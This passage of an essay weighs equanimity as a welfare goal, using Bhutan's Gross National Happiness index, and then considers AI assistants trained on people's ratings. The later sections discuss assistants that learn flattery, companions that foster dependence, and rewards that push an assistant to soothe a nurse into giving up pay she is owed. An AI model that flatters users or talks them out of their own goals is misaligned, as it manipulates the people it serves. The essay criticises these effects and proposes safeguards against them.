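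Equanimity could instead be one good among several, alongside love, knowledge and freedom. This avoids the problems of the sleeper and the prisoner, who both lack some of the other goods. But it is hard to show that equanimity is good in itself and not just for its effects. Suppose Marta and Ines had the same friends, work and pleasures until the merger, and that only Marta needed them to last. Their lives would differ mainly in Marta's worry and her later bitterness. A hedonist can explain why those are bad without listing equanimity as a separate good. Perfectionists have a better case for including it, since seeing one's situation clearly and responding well to it is plausibly part of living well even when it is painful.

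Equanimity might also be a condition for enjoying everything else. Ricard comes close to saying this. He grants that it is "eminently desirable" to have a long and healthy life, to love and be loved, and to live in a free country where justice is respected, and he says that pleasure "adorns happiness" if a person enjoys it without grasping. But "condition" is slightly too strong, because excitable people who cling to their children get enormous joy from them. The most defensible claim is that equanimity helps people have other goods with less anxiety and bear their loss more easily. Hedonists, most want-satisfaction theorists and perfectionists can all accept that, and so can a Buddhist who doesn't believe in rebirth. It gives Marta a reason to learn to meditate after the merger, but not a reason to stop looking for another job.

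## Could governments or AI systems aim at equanimity?

Marta can judge for herself whether meditation helps her. If she came home from a retreat calm but indifferent to her husband, she could stop going. But a minister or a software company pursuing happiness on her behalf can't feel her calm, so they have to rely on a score, and the easiest way to raise it may not be the best for her. They may also have interests of their own, as her old hospital would if it could persuade its nurses to stop wanting their overtime. Equanimity is a riskier goal than most in this respect, because a government could try to make people calm about housing by changing their attitude instead of building houses.

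### Bhutan's idea of enough

Bhutan, a Buddhist kingdom, is the best-known state to have made happiness an official goal. According to *Gross National Happiness*, by the Oxford University poverty research centre OPHI, Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, coined the phrase "gross national happiness" in the late 1970s and said it was more important than gross domestic product. Bhutanese researchers later built an index to measure it. They ask people about 33 conditions in nine equally weighted areas of life: psychological well-being, health, education, use of time, culture, government, community, the environment and living standards. Each condition has a level that counts as enough, and a person is "happy" if she reaches that level in conditions that make up at least 66% of the total weight.

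The Gross National Happiness index counts calm and contentment under psychological well-being, which covers life satisfaction, positive and negative emotions, and spirituality, according to a Romanian news report, Știrile ProTV's *Țara care folosește indicatorul de Fericire Națională Brută*. This is one of nine areas and carries 11% of the weight. An anxious, discontented person with enough of everything else would score 89%, well above the 77% that makes someone "deeply happy". A hermit with a perfectly quiet mind would earn those 11 points but lose as many for having no income, possessions or house. Within each area, the index also gives less weight to people's reports of their own states than to more objective conditions. It mainly measures how well a person's life is going, and only slightly measures happiness as a state of mind.

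This protects it from adaptive preferences, since a woman who has accepted never going to school still counts as lacking schooling. If the government ran a meditation class in every village that made people calmer but changed nothing else about their lives, nobody's score could rise by more than 11 points.

The researchers calculate the index as

$$G=H+(1-H)\times A$$

where $H$ is the share of people who are happy and $A$ is the average score of everyone else. The table shows how the 2022 figure of 0.781 arises, apart from a small rounding difference.

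| Group | Score | Share of people | Average score | Adds to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeply happy | 77% or more | 9.5% | 80.9% | 0.095 |
| Extensively happy | 66% to 76.9% | 38.6% | 70.8% | 0.386 |
| Narrowly happy | 50% to 65.9% | 45.5% | 59.7% | 0.272 |
| Unhappy | under 50% | 6.4% | 45.2% | 0.029 |

Someone who scores 66% adds as much to the index as someone who scores 90%, so a government trying to raise it has no reason to make happy people happier. This reflects the idea that people can have enough, which Epicurus would have approved of. If the government instead tried to maximise the average score, which was about 65% in 2022, ten more points for a deeply happy official would count as much as ten more for a farmer without clean water.

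But the cut-off creates its own distortion. Raising a person from 40% to 60% adds 0.2 to her contribution, while raising another from 60% to 66% adds 0.4, because the second person now counts as happy. Officials who cared only about the index would help people just below the cut-off and neglect the worst off. Anyone can check for this, since the researchers publish separate figures for the four groups.

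### What the 2022 results show

The index rose from 0.743 in 2010 to 0.756 in 2015 and 0.781 in 2022, the latest edition, for which researchers interviewed 11,052 people. The share of people who were happy rose from 40.9% in 2010 to 48.1% in 2022. *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies, 2023) attributes the rise since 2015 mainly to better housing, income, schooling, services and literacy, and to more positive emotions. Over the same period, mental health got worse, people had fewer healthy days, and they took less part in culture and politics. If Bhutan had measured only pleasant emotions, the results would have shown an improvement and none of these declines.

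News reports made the results look better than they were. Nation Thailand's *Bhutan* reported that 93.6% of Bhutanese were happy, but that figure includes "narrowly happy" people, who fall short of the cut-off. It also presented the survey as a challenge to the idea that income and happiness go together, because 29.2% of the poorest group were happy. But 59% of the richest group were happy, about twice the share among the poorest. Part of this link is built into the measure, because income is one of the 33 conditions.

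Emigration raises a more serious doubt about the index. *Why Bhutan is about more than Gross National Happiness*, a column by Roy sceptical of the country's image, cites an estimate that 66,000 Bhutanese live abroad, compared with a population of about 765,000. Emigrants don't answer the survey, so the index could rise because discontented people had left. The prime minister, Tshering Tobgay, told parliament in 2025 that the government couldn't stop people leaving. Rather than telling them to want less, he said that if they were going for the money, the government should look for ways to create jobs with comparable pay.

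The index also includes a standard that some Bhutanese may not share. One condition is keeping to Driglam Namzha, the national code of etiquette and dress. The share of people who met this condition fell by 12.2 percentage points between 2015 and 2022, and the prime minister at the time, Lotay Tshering, wanted policies to reverse the fall. A young woman in Thimphu who prefers jeans scores lower on this condition, though it is hard to see how wearing them makes her life worse. If the government pushed her to follow the code, it would be correcting her idea of a good life rather than helping her live by it.

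No measure avoids this problem entirely. Gulf News' *World's happiest countries* reports that Finland came first in the 2026 World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by where people place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Indonesia came first in an Ipsos survey of 29 countries, which ranks them by the share of people who say they are happy. A government that wanted to copy the happiest country would first have to decide what it meant by happiness.

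### Assistants that learn from approval

Bhutan plans to hold a happiness summit in March 2027, and Business Bhutan's *Bhutan to Host Global Summit of Happiness in 2027* lists the effect of AI on meaningful work among the summit's topics. AI assistants may affect happiness more directly than any ministry does, because people ask them about their marriages, jobs and worries.

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The developer then trains a second model to predict these choices by giving each reply a score, $r$, so that the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

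$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This is the curve from the Rasch model, applied to two replies instead of a person and a statement. The developer then adjusts the assistant until it tends to write replies with high scores. This works well when a rater can see immediately whether a reply is good, as with computer code, but the score does not measure how the person was doing a month later.

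Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such training teaches assistants to please. They cite findings that assistants endorse questionable views of a situation much more often than people do, and that users readily take personal advice from assistants but their well-being does not improve. They also note that OpenAI withdrew updates that made its assistant flatter users too much. Some users then complained that the assistant had become cold, so a developer that simply follows complaints could swing back and forth between flattery and coldness.

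Training on long-term results instead is difficult because they arrive late and have many causes. Suppose Marta asks an assistant in November whether to apply for a job in another city, and by spring she is happier. The advice may have helped, but so may the new job, the warmer weather or her husband. Raters produce thousands of judgements a day, so training tends to rely on their ratings. Anderson's team add that companies that earn money when people use their product have little reason to find out whether those people would be better off using it less.

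Social media companies had the same problem earlier. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) attributes it to their targets, such as clicks and time on the site, which had too short a time horizon and left out people who are affected but don't use the product. A system with these targets learns to supply outrage if that holds attention. A target of calm would avoid that result, but it could also be too short-term and leave out people who don't use the product.

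Some of the criticism comes from developers' own staff. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), who work at Google Research and Google DeepMind, argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers should train for well-being over much longer periods. Their paper doesn't commit Google to doing so. They also describe the evidence as mixed. AI companions have reduced chronic loneliness in some people who already had a moderate number of friends, but people can also come to depend on the companions and lose patience with the demands of human relationships.

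That last effect would make the ratings unreliable. Someone who talks every evening to a companion that never sulks or disagrees may begin to find her friends tiring. She will then rate the companion more highly because it has partly shaped her preferences, although it hasn't improved and her life may have got worse.

### Scoring assistants on flourishing

An obvious remedy is to test assistants on something broader than approval. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing (2025)* introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Gloo, a technology company, commissioned. The benchmark borrows a definition of flourishing from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". By this definition, a serene but friendless person isn't flourishing, so an assistant couldn't score well just by calming people down. But the definition doesn't settle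 what makes an aspect of life good, and Gloo's researchers call the benchmark a starting point.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) gives a more specific answer, and its reviewers came from theology and applied ministry as well as psychology and computer science. Every benchmark of flourishing includes some view of what a good life is, and the view is clearer from this title than from most. If a man told an assistant that he was thinking of leaving his family to live as a monk, a Theravāda teacher and a Protestant minister might rate the same reply very differently. A benchmark also scores what an assistant writes, and better answers may not improve people's lives.

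Another objection is that a company could choose good values and still have no right to choose them for everyone. Umbrello (2026), in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, finds this argument in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which objects to aligning AI with privately chosen values, however well this is done, because the public had no part in the decision. Bhutan has an advantage here because gross national happiness is in its constitution and a prime minister has to defend the policy in parliament. An AI assistant that encouraged non-attachment in a hundred countries would have no equivalent constitution or parliament to answer to.

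### Prompting a model with Buddhist ideas

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (Laukkonen, Inglis, Chandaria and colleagues, 2025) applies contemplative ideas to AI less to make users calm than to make powerful systems safe. It proposes four principles. *Mindfulness* means that a system monitors its own reasoning for goals that its designers didn't intend. *Emptiness*, which is something like non-attachment for a machine, means that it treats no goal as absolute and would give one up if there were good reason to. *Non-duality* means that it draws no sharp line between its own interests and those of others, and *boundless care* means that it tries to reduce everyone's suffering.

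The team tested the idea by adding such instructions to requests to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On 100 harmful requests from a safety benchmark, replies scored about one standard deviation higher with the contemplative instructions than without (*d* = 0.96). Another language model did the scoring, and it may have scored replies higher just for sounding caring. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, the instructions increased cooperation with an effect size above 7. Effects on people are almost never that large. A model tends to answer the same question similarly each time, so the standard deviation was probably tiny, and even a small change would then produce a large effect size.

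These results may not apply to newer models. *Toward Contemplative LLM (2026)* offers a method for rerunning such tests with different models and measures, and warns that a new model can make earlier findings obsolete almost at once. *Worldviews in Large Language Models (2026)* tried the team's 171-word prompt on several models. The prompt moved two of their scores about 0.6 standard deviations towards the human average, but it also changed more than half of their positions in a survey of worldviews. Models became more likely to endorse determinism and the idea that truth is relative, and less likely to endorse achievement as the purpose of life. A developer who added the prompt for safety might therefore unintentionally change the advice Marta gets about looking for another job.

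Some Buddhists have doubts as well. Scammell, in *Emptiness and Emerging AI*, describes a 2025 meeting in London between several of the paper's co-authors and Buddhist teachers, some of whom were "skeptical but curious" about turning emptiness into algorithms. Teachers use the word for something they say no description captures, while a programmer needs an exact definition. *ArGen (2025)*, which describes an AI system based on Hindu and other Indian ideas of duty and non-violence, concedes that code can't fully capture such ideas. People at the London meeting also discussed how to test a model for wisdom. One suggestion was to repeat a question until the model got angry, but a machine with no wisdom could pass that test if it couldn't get angry. Another suggestion, to study how conversations affect the human, would be more informative.

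Laukkonen's team anticipate some of the criticism, accepting that a model may have no experience but arguing that it could still act as a wise person would. They also worry that companies will call a product "mindful" to market it, and suggest independent certification, as for organic food. Laukkonen has since led *Positive Alignment (2026)*, which has co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so people at the largest developers are interested in building AI for flourishing. Buddhist institutions have had less influence. Travagnin (2026), in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, writes that Buddhists mostly use AI that others have built and have put far less effort into shaping it.

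### Three replies to an angry nurse

In this invented example, Rosa, a nurse at Marta's old hospital, is owed $800 for two months of overtime. Late one evening, she writes to an AI assistant that she is furious. It could reply in three ways.

- It tells her that the managers are thieves and helps her to write a scathing message to the entire hospital.
- It takes her through a breathing exercise, says that the payroll office is probably under strain, and asks whether the grievance is doing her any good. After half an hour, she decides that the money isn't worth the upset.
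- It asks what her payslips and rota show, drafts a claim with a date for an answer, and mentions that her union may know of other nurses in the same position. It offers the breathing exercise if she is having trouble sleeping.

| | Chance of getting the money, out of 10 | Mood in an hour, out of 10 | Calm, out of 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheers her on | 3 | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| Soothes her | 1 | 7 | 9 | 17 |
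| Helps her to claim | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

A developer who trained the assistant to improve Rosa's mood would get the cheering reply. A developer who had read about equanimity and trained it to make her calm instead would get the soothing reply, and might think this was better. Only the third reply gives her a good chance of being paid, and it scores worst on mood because filling in a claim at eleven at night is unpleasant.

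The gap between what Rosa wants and what she has would close if the hospital paid her or if she stopped wanting the money. An assistant can't make the hospital pay, but it can talk to Rosa for as long as she likes, so if the developer rewards it for closing the gap, training will push it towards changing what she wants. This can happen without anyone intending it, because soothing replies score well.

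The harm grows when many people use the same assistant. If 200 nurses were each owed $800 and each went to bed reconciled to the loss, the hospital would keep $160,000, and no nurse would learn that the others had been angry too. Public grief and shared outrage have often led people to act together, and Denton and colleagues worry that this pressure may weaken if people take their distress to a private assistant instead. They describe this as a risk, not a measured effect. In Rosa's case, the harm would be worse if the hospital paid for the assistant.

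Soothing is sometimes the right reply. The hospital may have gone bankrupt and have no money to pay anyone, in which case Rosa needs help coping with the loss. Or she may have misread her payslip and need to look at it again. An assistant can tell these cases apart by first asking what happened, but training it to calm people gives it no reason to ask.

### Testing the safeguards

**The person's own endorsement.** It is better to ask Rosa what she wants before the conversation than to ask afterwards whether she was glad of it. After the soothing reply she would probably say yes, just as Beth, the prisoner in Hemmerich's example, would be content once she had taken the pill. Anderson and colleagues suggest that users should choose whether the assistant carries out a task, thinks it through with them or challenges them, and that it should have to explain any disagreement and let the user overrule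 it. If it asked Rosa whether she wanted help with getting the money or with minding less, she would almost certainly say the money. She might say the opposite at the end of a double shift, so it would be sensible to ask again in the morning before she gave up the claim.

Anderson's team also recommend measuring later results, such as regret and progress towards goals. Evaluators won't catch the soothing reply by measuring regret, because if Rosa has truly stopped wanting the money, she has nothing to regret. They will catch it by measuring progress only if they use the goals she had when the conversation began.

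A rule against changing people's wants unasked would, taken literally, stop an assistant from being useful. If it told Rosa that her overtime was on the second page of her payslip, she would stop wanting the hospital to pay her, as she should. A narrower rule would let the assistant give her facts and reasons but forbid developers to reward it for making a want disappear. They could record what she asked for in her first message and score the conversation against that, so the soothing reply would get 1 out of 10 however peaceful she felt. The assistant could still refuse to help with some wants, such as a wish for revenge on the payroll clerk.

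**Several measures.** Using more than one measure does not by itself rule out the soothing reply. In the table, that reply has the highest total because its 9 for calm offsets its 1 for money. Bhutan's method does slightly better because it gives no extra credit for scores above the threshold for "enough". If that threshold is 5 out of 10, the soothing reply gives Rosa enough on two of the three measures. That is 67%, just above Bhutan's cut-off of 66%, so she would still count as happy. Only a rule that she must have enough on *every* measure would exclude the reply. Such a rule becomes harder to satisfy as developers add measures, and for some problems no reply would pass, so they would have to decide which few things an assistant may never trade away. What the user is owed seems a good candidate.

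**Equanimity as a skill.** The remaining safeguard is to let people learn equanimity from an assistant without training it to make them as calm as possible. Rosa might ask for help with sleeping before she meets the payroll manager. The assistant could teach her an exercise, and once she could sleep, making her calmer would not count toward its success. Developers could test whether the exercise worked in a separate trial, as researchers do with meditation courses, and keep the calm scores out of the assistant's training. The results so far suggest that an honest assistant wouldn't promise much from a ten-minute session. A good trial would also test how people cope on days when they can't use the assistant, because someone who can calm down only by talking to it has become dependent on it instead of learning the skill.

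Being offered a breathing exercise by her employer is different for Rosa from finding one herself. If the hospital supplies the assistant and it suggests the exercise whenever a nurse mentions pay, she may reasonably conclude that her employer wants her to drop the subject. That assistant should deal with the complaint first and mention the exercise only if she asks.
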